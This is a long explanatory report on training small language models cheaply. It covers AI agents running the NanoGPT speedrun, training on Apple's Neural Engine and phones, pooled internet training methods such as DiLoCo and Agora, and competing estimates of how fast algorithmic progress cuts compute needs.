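In Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent repeatedly changes the training code, runs a short test, and keeps the change if the result improves. METR reports that this has produced speed-ups in nanochat. The same set-up has become a contest to train the best small model on a small compute budget. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported that the company's system reached the previous best result 1.3 times as fast. According to Wang (2026), Recursive's system also cut the NanoGPT record by 3 per cent, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

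The most detailed account of AI agents working on the speedrun is Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). In May, the company let two agents, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and one using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, work on a version of the speedrun for two weeks. They could change only the optimizer and related settings, and their score was the number of updates needed to reach the target, regardless of time.

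The agents did about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on H200s. The best entry needed 2,930 updates, 2 per cent fewer than the human record of 2,990. At $4 an hour, the H200 price that Luo and colleagues use, the search would have cost about $56,000. As with Puro-2B, someone repeating the recipe can skip this cost.

The agents were good at tuning settings and combining published methods, but not at inventing new ones. When Prime Intellect required original ideas, none beat the baseline. Staff intervened about 100 times, partly because Claude kept stopping to ask for directions. The agents tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. Removing unnecessary parts from Claude's final entry saved about 20 updates, equal to a third of its lead over the human record.

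People soon moved ahead again. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from August 2026, covers 153 agent runs with 18 AI models. By then the human record was 2,600 updates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the number of updates from 3,290 to 2,726, which is 82 per cent of the way to the human record. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, needed 2,920. The agents had plenty of time and hardware. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes runs of up to eight days on eight H200s each.

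### What carries over to other models and machines

A method that saves compute in a 124-million-parameter model may save less in a larger one. Jordan accepts that this is true of some of the speedrun's methods, such as capping the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. To test the rest, he scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, while Karpathy's program needed $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the original size, the speedrun was by then 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as Karpathy's program. Most of the gain therefore remained at twelve times the size, although the two comparisons used different targets.

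Gundlach also found similar gains across model sizes, with slightly larger ones in small models. Some of these gains may come from settings that work at only one size. In nanochat, for example, a batch size chosen for a 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one. Karpathy accepts only changes that work for models of different depths, which makes nanochat's records somewhat more likely to carry over than the speedrun's. Large developers use Muon, so at least one contest method can carry over to very large models.

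Nearly 100 records have been measured against the same text, so some of the gains may also come from tuning methods to that text or to the way they are scored. Jordan's significance test guards against lucky runs, but not against this kind of tuning. One 2026 record saved a quarter of a second by ruling out impossible tokens when measuring the final loss, which improves the score but not the training.

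OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest requires the complete entry to be smaller than 16 million bytes and the model to train in less than ten minutes on eight H100s. The entry with the lowest prediction error wins, so contestants concentrate on compression. Some also continue training the model during the evaluation. Because the contest tests how much a tiny file can do, its results don't show how much compute a normal model needs.

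For someone with gaming cards, the FLOP savings are the most useful part of these contests, because a method that needs fewer tokens should need fewer on any chip. The time savings carry over less well, because several records depend on code written for the H100, including the fast attention program FlashAttention-3, or on exchanging gradients over links about seven times as fast as a gaming card's.

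Larger hobby projects give some idea of what the contests' methods can do with more compute. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes little-lm, a model inspired by nanochat. Its developer debugged it on an RTX 5090, then trained it for 43 hours on eight rented B200s, NVIDIA's newer data-centre chips. By the compute rule, the run took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, 35 times as much as nanochat's January run. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2 and 0.310 for an earlier nanochat model that cost about the same. Part of that improvement came from newer chips rather than better training methods.

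## Prototypes and simulations: phones, tablets and pooled home machines

The public contests run on data-centre chips, and even Puro-2B needed dozens of gaming cards in one cluster. Far more people own a phone, a tablet or an ordinary home computer. A few projects have trained small models on such devices or joined home machines into one training run over the internet, while others have only simulated doing so.

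### Training on Apple's Neural Engine

Apple has built a Neural Engine, which speeds up the matrix arithmetic in neural networks, into its phone chips since 2017 and its Mac chips since 2020. Nearly every iPhone and iPad in use has one, according to *Apple Neural Engine*, a guide from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Bryngelson, 2026). Apple provides software for running models on the Neural Engine but not for training them on it.

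Two small projects have trained language models on the engine, both on Macs. *ANE Training*, by a developer known as maderix, reports that one training step on an M4 chip took 91 milliseconds for a model with 109 million parameters and 412 milliseconds for one with 596 million. Training used only about 5 to 9 per cent of the engine's peak, which the project measured at 18.6 TFLOP/s. The developer warns that some coverage exaggerated the results, and that the method can't replace GPUs for anything beyond small research models.

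*Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) used a Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip and 64 GB of memory to train a 110-million-parameter model on simple stories for 1,000 updates, which took 22.4 minutes. The reported speed was 0.656 TFLOP/s, about 3.5 per cent of the peak for the chip's Neural Engine. This excludes the time spent loading new weights into the engine after each update, which was more than a third of the total time. Including loading time lowers the speed to about 0.41 TFLOP/s, just over 2 per cent of the peak.

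Orion's run did not produce a useful model. It used about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP, and nanochat's January run used nearly 80,000 times as much. Kumaresan gives the final loss as 8.9 in one place and 9.6 in another. At 8.9, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 7,300, compared with 1 in 32,000 for random guessing. An earlier, slower version of the software reached a loss of 6.2 after the same number of updates. Kumaresan attributes the difference to the order of the training text, but the gap is large enough that a fault in the faster version is also possible. The run does show that the engine can train for 1,000 updates without numerical errors that stop learning, which an older program could not do.

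Utilisation is low partly because the engine does only some of the work. In both projects, it runs the forward pass and carries the error back through the layers. The Mac's main processor calculates the weight gradients, which is about a third of the matrix arithmetic, and runs the optimizer.

Starting each task also takes time. On an M1 Max, Bryngelson measured a peak of about 12 TFLOP/s and a delay of at least 0.23 milliseconds per task. In that time the engine could perform 2.8 billion FLOP, about as many as one layer of a 110-million-parameter model needs for a forward pass over 200 tokens. With such a small model, the delay can therefore last as long as the computation. Kumaresan cites earlier tests by maderix in which long chains of operations reached 94 per cent utilisation and single operations about 30 per cent. Software might therefore recover some of the lost speed if it can give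 the engine longer tasks.

None of these results comes from a phone. Bryngelson's measurements are mainly from M1 and M5 chips, and the guide's account of phone chips relies largely on analysing Apple's software. On paper, a phone's engine is nearly as fast as a Mac's: Chen lists 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the iPhone 16, and Apple advertises 38 trillion for the M4 Max. But a phone has much less memory, reads it more slowly and has no fan. An iPad with an M-series chip would be closer to the Macs in these tests, but it also has no fan.

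### A phone as a helper

Chen did use real phones, but to help a computer train an image classifier. The phone was connected to the computer by cable. The computer ran the early layers of the model and the phone ran the later ones. The devices processed the images in small groups so that both could run at the same time. The table shows the time for 20 batches of 128 images.

| Computer and phone | Computer alone | With the phone | Time saved |
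|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 desktop, iPhone 11 Pro | 263 s | 204 s | 22% |
| 2013 desktop, iPhone 16 | 263 s | 146 s | 44% |
| 2023 MacBook with its GPU unused, iPhone 16 | 180 s | 134 s | 25% |

The savings depend on the computers being very slow. By Chen's figures, the iPhone 16 has about 30 times the peak speed of the desktop's processor, so a perfect division of the work would have saved about 97 per cent of the time. The MacBook would probably have gained little from the phone if it had used its own GPU. Chen also tried larger models, including language models, and found the phone impractical for them.

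Heat would reduce the savings in a longer run. When Chen overloaded the iPhone 11 Pro, it began to slow down after about 17 batches.

### What one phone could do in a year

A simple calculation gives an upper estimate of what a phone could contribute. Xue and colleagues assume that a phone has a peak speed of about 6 TFLOP/s and sits idle for 8 hours a day. At 40 per cent utilisation, a normal figure for a data-centre GPU, it would perform this much arithmetic in a year:

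(6 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.4 × 8 hours × 3,600 seconds × 365 days ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

Nanochat matched GPT-2 with 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, so the phone would need about 1.7 years to do the same arithmetic.

The 40 per cent is a guess, and measured speeds give longer times:

| Basis | Sustained speed | FLOP in a year of 8-hour days | Time to match nanochat's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed phone, 40% utilisation | 2.4 TFLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^19 | 1.7 years |
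| iPhone 17 Pro, measured while fine-tuning | about 1.8 TFLOP/s | 1.9 × 10^19 | 2.3 years |
| M4 Neural Engine, *ANE Training* | 0.9–1.7 TFLOP/s | 1.0–1.8 × 10^19 | 2.5–4.4 years |
| M4 Max Neural Engine, Orion with loading time | 0.41 TFLOP/s | 4.4 × 10^18 | 10 years |

The iPhone figure is the best guide because it comes from fine-tuning tests by Geyko and colleagues and already includes the slowdown from heat. It corresponds to 30 per cent of the assumed peak, but even that may be too high for pre-training. Geyko and colleagues trained only a small adapter, so their phone could skip most of the weight gradients. If it did, its real speed was nearer 1.2 TFLOP/s, and the run would take 3.4 years.

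Memory is a bigger problem than speed. Training a model of GPT-2's size takes 24 GB, while one app on a recent iPhone can use about 6 GB. Halving the memory per parameter would still require 12 GB. Offloading gets around this limit on gaming cards, but it doesn't help much on a phone because the phone's processors share a single pool of memory. Even the largest model that could fit, with 375 million parameters, would take 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train on 20 tokens per parameter, or nearly 11 months of 8-hour days at the measured speed.

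The phone would also have to be plugged in, as Xue and colleagues assume. Bryngelson measured about 0.37 picojoules per FLOP on the M1 Max's engine at full speed. At that rate, nanochat's run would take about 4.4 kilowatt-hours. That much electricity is cheap from a wall socket, but it equals roughly 300 full charges of a 15-watt-hour phone battery. A phone running at low utilisation would probably use more energy.

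### Training apart and synchronising rarely

Since one phone or home computer is so slow, several projects have tried to combine many machines. The difficulty is that ordinary training exchanges gradients at every update. A method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets each machine train by itself for a while:

1. Every machine starts with the same weights and its own share of the text.
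2. It trains for a fixed number of steps, H, with an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends the difference to the others.
4. The machines average the differences, and a second, "outer" optimizer uses the average like a gradient to update the shared weights.
5. Every machine copies the new weights and starts again.

With M machines, the average difference is:

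Δ = (1/M) × sum over all machines of (old weights − new weights)

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 on one machine and 0.96 on another. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, so their average, Δ, is 0.07. Subtracting Δ from the old weight gives 0.93, the same as averaging the two new weights. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also has momentum, so it moves the weight further if earlier rounds pushed it in the same direction. The finished model is much better with momentum than with plain averaging.

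Synchronising once every H steps divides the amount of data sent by H. A home upload of a 2-billion-parameter model takes 7 to 13 minutes, which would average 8 to 16 seconds per step with H at 50. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in fragments while training continues. Adding 4-bit compression reduces the demand on the network about 100-fold, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

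DiLoCo doesn't solve the memory problem, because every machine still holds the whole model. The original method also makes the machines wait for the slowest one. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes this synchronisation as brittle when machines are slow or fail briefly, and both are common with home machines.

### Decoupled DiLoCo in Google's data centres

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a way to train a model on separate groups of chips without making them wait for one another. A central program collects weights from the groups, waits briefly for any that are late, then merges whatever has arrived, giving more influence to groups that have processed more text. A group that fails can catch up later without stopping the others.

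The real training in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) took place on TPUs, Google's data-centre chips. The paper reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation would have allowed.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight groups, their system spent 88 per cent of its capacity on useful training. A conventional system spent 58 per cent if it could continue without its failed chips and 27 per cent if it could not. The team then trained real 5-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens while imitating these failures. The two methods that could work around failures produced models with nearly equal average scores on language tests, 69.8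 and 69.7.

Another test is closer to the case of idle home machines. It imitated computers that are free only at certain hours by starting with four groups of chips and adding more for part of the run. Adding 12 groups for half of the computation cut training time by 38 per cent without making the model noticeably worse.

The method still needs better connections than most homes have. In a simulation with eight data centres, it reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84, or about 105 MB/s. That is 10 to 20 times the 5 to 10 MB/s that Xue and colleagues use for home upload speed.

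### Sharing out the experts

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, presents SPES, a method that reduces the memory each machine needs to train a mixture-of-experts model. Every machine stores all the experts but trains only those assigned to it and the parts of the model that all tokens use. The other experts stay frozen until the next synchronisation, so the machine doesn't need to store gradients or running averages for them.

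The main test model had 2.1 billion parameters, and each of 16 machines trained about 0.7 billion of them. Training a parameter requires storing four numbers, while a frozen parameter requires only one, so each machine stored 4.2 billion numbers instead of 8.4 billion. With activations and other data included, each machine's total fell from 55 GB with DiLoCo to 35 GB.

Frozen experts learn nothing from the tokens they process, which wastes some of the text. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues blended similar experts together early in training. This raised a smaller model's average score from 49.0 to 51.0, compared with 50.0 for ordinary training on the same text.

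SPES did not run on consumer hardware or home connections. The 16 machines used L40S data-centre cards with 48 GB of memory each, and 35 GB would be slightly more than an RTX 5090 can hold. Zhang and colleagues describe the training as running over the internet, but they list a 17-gigabit Ethernet network, which is at least 200 times as fast as a home upload connection.

### Open training runs over the internet

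*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) was the largest open training run as of March 2026, according to its developers. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. A program checked whether each participant's changes reduced the model's loss, and a blockchain system paid participants for useful work.

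The participants synchronised every 30 steps and compressed their changes before sending them. In each block of 4,096 weights, the software sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore needed 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send every change at 32 bits. The software saved the changes it had not sent and added most of them to the next round, so little information was permanently lost.

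With this compression, each participant had to upload about 2 GB per round, which would take three to seven minutes on a home connection. Memory is the main reason home computers couldn't take part. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes up 1.15 terabytes, the combined memory of 36 RTX 5090s. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200 data-centre chips.

The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, the finished model did worse, scoring 80.6 against Llama's 84.3. The comparison is rough because the training data differed, but the result shows that a large model can be trained with infrequent, compressed synchronisation.

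The best evidence that pooled gaming cards can train a language model comes from the company Pluralis. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The run used 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs connected over the internet.

Agora splits the model into seven groups of layers, and each machine holds only one. If the groups were equal, each would need about 20 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card if the activations are small. Splitting the model this way adds communication, because activations have to travel from one machine to the next for every batch of text, so Agora compresses them about 100-fold. Machines that hold the same layers also average a small part of their weights from time to time, in the background. Lightweight programs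 send each batch along the fastest available route and avoid machines that have failed.

Although machines joined the pool 669 times and left it 607 times, the loss stayed close to that of an ordinary run. The pool processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a group of H100s with the same total peak speed would have.

However, contributors supplied only 8 per cent of the run's peak speed, according to a snapshot of its dashboard from Pluralis, which operated the machines that supplied the rest. The contributors' share was about 2,270 TFLOP/s, equal to eleven RTX 5090s. Some of their machines may not have been in homes, since Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says its runs combine home GPUs with rented cloud machines. The run shows that gaming cards can help train an 8.6-billion-parameter model, but not that they could have trained it by themselves.

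An earlier model used more consumer hardware but received much less training. Pluralis reports that more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs took part in training the 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36.6 billion tokens, fewer than five per parameter. In its latest run, in September 2026, the company tested new software by training a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens.

The table compares these runs, with training compute calculated from the usual rule.

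| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis, 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
| SPES | 2.1 billion, 0.8 billion active | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 16 data-centre cards |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | company machines, plus contributors' cards |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | groups of at least eight B200s |

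If contributors supplied 8 per cent of Pluralis-8B's computation throughout training, they performed about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Puro-2B's gaming cards, connected by a fast local network, performed about eight times as much in 18 days.

### Thousands of phones in simulation

The evidence for pooled phones comes from simulations and estimates. Xue and colleagues designed a system called CLEAVE, in which a central server stores the weights and splits every matrix multiplication among the phones. The server sends each phone some rows of one matrix and some columns of the other, and the phone multiplies them and returns a small block of the result. Each phone needs little memory and receives more data than it sends, which suits home connections because downloads are usually faster than uploads.

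In the simulation, 512 phones process a batch of 131,072 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model in 16.6 seconds. The comparison system, an A100 that keeps part of the model in main memory, takes 33.6 seconds. Each phone has a peak speed of 6 TFLOP/s, downloads at 55 MB/s and uploads at 7.5 MB/s.

These upload speeds are too slow for the claimed time. Attention in each of the model's 40 layers includes four matrix multiplications that each produce 131,072 × 5,120 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the results of one multiplication take up 1.34 GB, and those from all 40 layers total 215 GB. Divided among 512 phones, that is about 420 MB each, which would take 56 seconds to upload. This is more than three times the claimed time for the whole batch, without counting the rest of the forward pass or any of the backward pass.

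The error seems to come from the worked example behind the figure, in which each phone calculates a block of 10 rows by 10 columns. At that size, 512 phones would produce 51,200 numbers in total, but a single multiplication has to produce 671 million.

Elsewhere, the paper gives a much longer time, 1,037 seconds, for the same model and batch with twice as many phones. At that speed, 1,024 phones running continuously would need about 65 years to train the model on 20 tokens per parameter. Even the faster figure is only about 7,900 tokens per second, almost the same speed that Schultheis and Alistarh measured on four RTX 4090s with a 14-billion-parameter model.

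CLEAVE's handling of lost phones is more promising, though also untested on real devices. If 1 per cent of phones disconnect each hour, a group of 1,024 loses one about every six minutes. The server then redistributes only the missing phone's small piece of work. The simulation assumes that phones disconnect independently, but many owners would unplug theirs at about the same time every morning.

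Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* that all smartphones made from 2020 to 2024 have a combined peak speed of 9,278 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They also estimate that 60,723 phones could match the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

The second estimate is far too low. It compares the peak speeds of phones and H100s in 32-bit arithmetic, but DeepSeek did most of its training in the much faster 8-bit format. It also assumes that the phones work in parallel without losses. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.788 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 57 days on 2,048 chips. Running 8 hours a day at the measured speed of an iPhone 17 Pro, about 1.1 million phones could do the same arithmetic in 57 days, 18 times as many as Shen and colleagues estimate. The average phone sold in 2024 is slower than that iPhone, and no phone could hold more than a tiny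 part of the model.

Pooling phones looks more practical for models small enough to fit on a single phone. A 200-million-parameter model takes up 3.2 GB of memory during training, which leaves some room for activations. With DiLoCo, a phone could train for 50 steps of 8,192 tokens each in about four and a half minutes at the measured iPhone speed, then upload its 400 MB of changes in 40 to 80 seconds. Covenant-72B's compression would cut the upload time to about a second. None of these projects has tried this on real phones, and it would work only for models about a tenth the size of Puro-2B. Larger models would have to be split between phones, which would need to exchange activations for every batch.

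## Statistics against experiments: how fast the compute requirement falls

The calculations for phones and gaming cards assume today's training methods. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so the same hardware can train a better model each year. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from less than twofold to 60-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that this rate caused more of the uncertainty in a model of self-accelerating AI research than all other inputs combined.

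Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Some compare models that companies have released, and others train old and new designs side by side.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the old method's training compute divided by the new method's, at equal performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f of the old method's compute, C:

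new method's compute = C ÷ f(C)

Suppose an old method reaches a certain loss with 10^20 FLOP and a new one reaches it with 2.5 × 10^19. The gain at 10^20 FLOP is then 4. If the gain is still 4 at 10^24 FLOP, the new method needs 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to match the old one. If it has grown to 40, the new method needs only 2.5 × 10^22. A gain that changes with compute is scale-dependent, and a test at 10^20 FLOP alone would not reveal the change.

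Some studies report the fall in the compute requirement as a yearly factor, and others as a halving time. Halving every 8 months equals a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year.

### Estimates from released models

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers had reported prediction error on a few standard texts. They began with a scaling law for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

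loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for a fixed percentage more every year. For example, if progress doubles the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective number of tokens every 12, their product, which represents effective compute, doubles every 8 months.

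The best estimate was that the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Later papers often quote this gain for 2012 to 2023, but halving every 8 months for eleven years would give more than 90,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They did not see even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, and they write that their work is not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. The effect of better methods is also hard to separate from the effect of more compute, because training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

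Whitfill (2025) also objects, in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, that the statistical model treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods, when some have better methods than others. If the quality of their methods also affects how much compute they choose to use, the model can't separate the effects of the two. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, called this a potentially devastating objection in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI. The bias could make the estimate too high or too low, and Ho writes that algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study found. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval is 1.5× to 64× a year.

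A second widely quoted figure, 3× a year, concerns the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with the same lead author, tracked the price of achieving a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, the researchers looked only at models that anyone can download and host, and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining fall, about 3× a year, to better algorithms.

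A model that takes less compute to run does not necessarily take less to train. If a developer halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as many tokens, each answer takes half the arithmetic but training takes twice as much. The rate of price decline in *The Price of Progress* also varied with the quality of the model. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group and 1.7 for the lowest.

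### The 60-fold estimate

The highest prominent estimate of how fast the training compute requirement falls comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher measured catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has.

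The method is simple:

1. Choose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks.
2. Find the first model to reach that score, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before.
3. Draw a line through those models and read off the yearly fall.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the results.

For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute requirement fell by a median of 16× a year across scores. The mean, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was about 60×. Scher forecast 20× for the following year, lower than the paper's title suggests, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

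Only a few models define each line, so one unusual model can change the slope enormously. Ho notes that one of Scher's score levels gave a rate of about 30,000× a year. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would be a 244-million-fold improvement over a year. But xAI may just have used more compute than it needed.

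*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a similar comparison. According to Ho's summary, its individual results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a central value of 10×. The comparison included too few models to check whether the rate depends on scale.

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so these studies use outside estimates. Scher's method is especially sensitive to errors in these estimates because it always picks the model with the lowest compute figure. It can count a model as a new record just because its compute was underestimated, and it usually leaves out models whose compute was overestimated.

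Using benchmarks biases the estimated rate of decline upward. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests without improving it as much elsewhere, and developers of newer models have had more opportunity to do this. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, also appear to need less compute by this measure, because the extra arithmetic happens when the model runs and doesn't count as training compute.

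Distillation matters most for small developers. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original BERT model's performance with about 3 per cent of its training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, the teacher model. Scher's catch-up rate also includes help from existing models, so it is a reasonable measure of how quickly others can copy an ability but a poor guide to how little compute the ability would take without a stronger model to learn from.

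The three main estimates therefore answer different questions:

| Study | Models from | What stays fixed | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | prediction error | about 2.8× in training compute |
| *The Price of Progress* | 2024–2025 | benchmark score | about 3× in arithmetic to run the model |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | average benchmark score | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) in training compute |

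*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of AI, gives the full range of estimates for how fast the compute requirement falls, from 3× to 60× a year.

### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to look for the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They began with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In tests called ablations, they swapped individual parts for older versions, retrained the model, and compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

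| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising numbers before each main calculation | normalising afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | older schedules | under 1.05× |

These gains did not multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four parts from around 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33 times. An old part can do more harm in a new model than it did in the model it came from. Luo and colleagues also multiplied separate gains to get their tenfold saving for Puro-2B, which is another reason to treat that figure with caution.

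The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a compressed memory forward, whereas a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. At the same loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

Three other improvements were hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying everything gives:

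7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

This is a generous total, since the gains may overlap, and it is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### How one change can give two different gains

To see whether the missing gains appear only in larger runs, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the lowest possible loss, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

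Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The larger exponent means the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute rises. The next table shows the effect at two levels of loss. The Transformer figures come from its curve, and the LSTM figures are the Transformer figures multiplied by the gains the paper reports.

| Loss above the minimum | Transformer needs | LSTM needs | Gain |
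|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^16 FLOP | 7.9× |
| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP | 29× |

Neither design changed between the two rows. Reaching the lower loss takes the Transformer 27 times as much compute as reaching the higher one, and it takes the LSTM 100 times as much. On these curves, the Transformer's compute advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Researchers who compared a small Transformer from one year with a large one from a later year could mistake this growing advantage for the effect of a series of new inventions.

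The second scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided their compute between parameters and tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. For 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan formula gives about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula that Gundlach and colleagues use gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens.

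The two rules lead to similar results at small scale. By the paper's formula, switching gives a gain of a factor of about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2 at 10^20, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. These figures come from a calculation that assumes the Chinchilla scaling law is correct, not from new training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

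352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The researchers' more exact total is 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for about 3.1 of its 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88 per cent. The remaining factor of 2.6 includes the assumed 2× for mixture of experts. The researchers left data and tokenizers out of the total because they considered those figures too uncertain. The total equals about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, and is a factor of 6.5 below 22,000.

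A 3,360-fold gain at this scale means that a modern recipe with about 4 × 10^18 FLOP could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute, so the figure describes how inefficient the old design would have been at that scale. It doesn't measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

The rate also depends on the choice of reference. If developers keep increasing the compute used to train mixture-of-experts Transformers, the models' gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year. Their gain over ordinary dense Transformers is a constant 2 in the paper's calculation, so its growth rate is zero.

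### Weaknesses of the experiments

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, data-centre chips from 2017. By the compute rule, the largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. Even the 29-fold gain is partly extrapolated, because it assumes an LSTM trained with 10^18 FLOP, about ten times the compute used for the largest LSTM in the study.

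Small errors in the exponents grow large over such distances. When the researchers varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total throughout this range, so the finding that a few changes dominate is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

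The LSTMs may also have had worse settings than the Transformers. The researchers tuned the learning rate for both and checked that adding a second layer did not help the LSTM. But other laboratories have spent years working out how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings could narrow the gap or change its slope.

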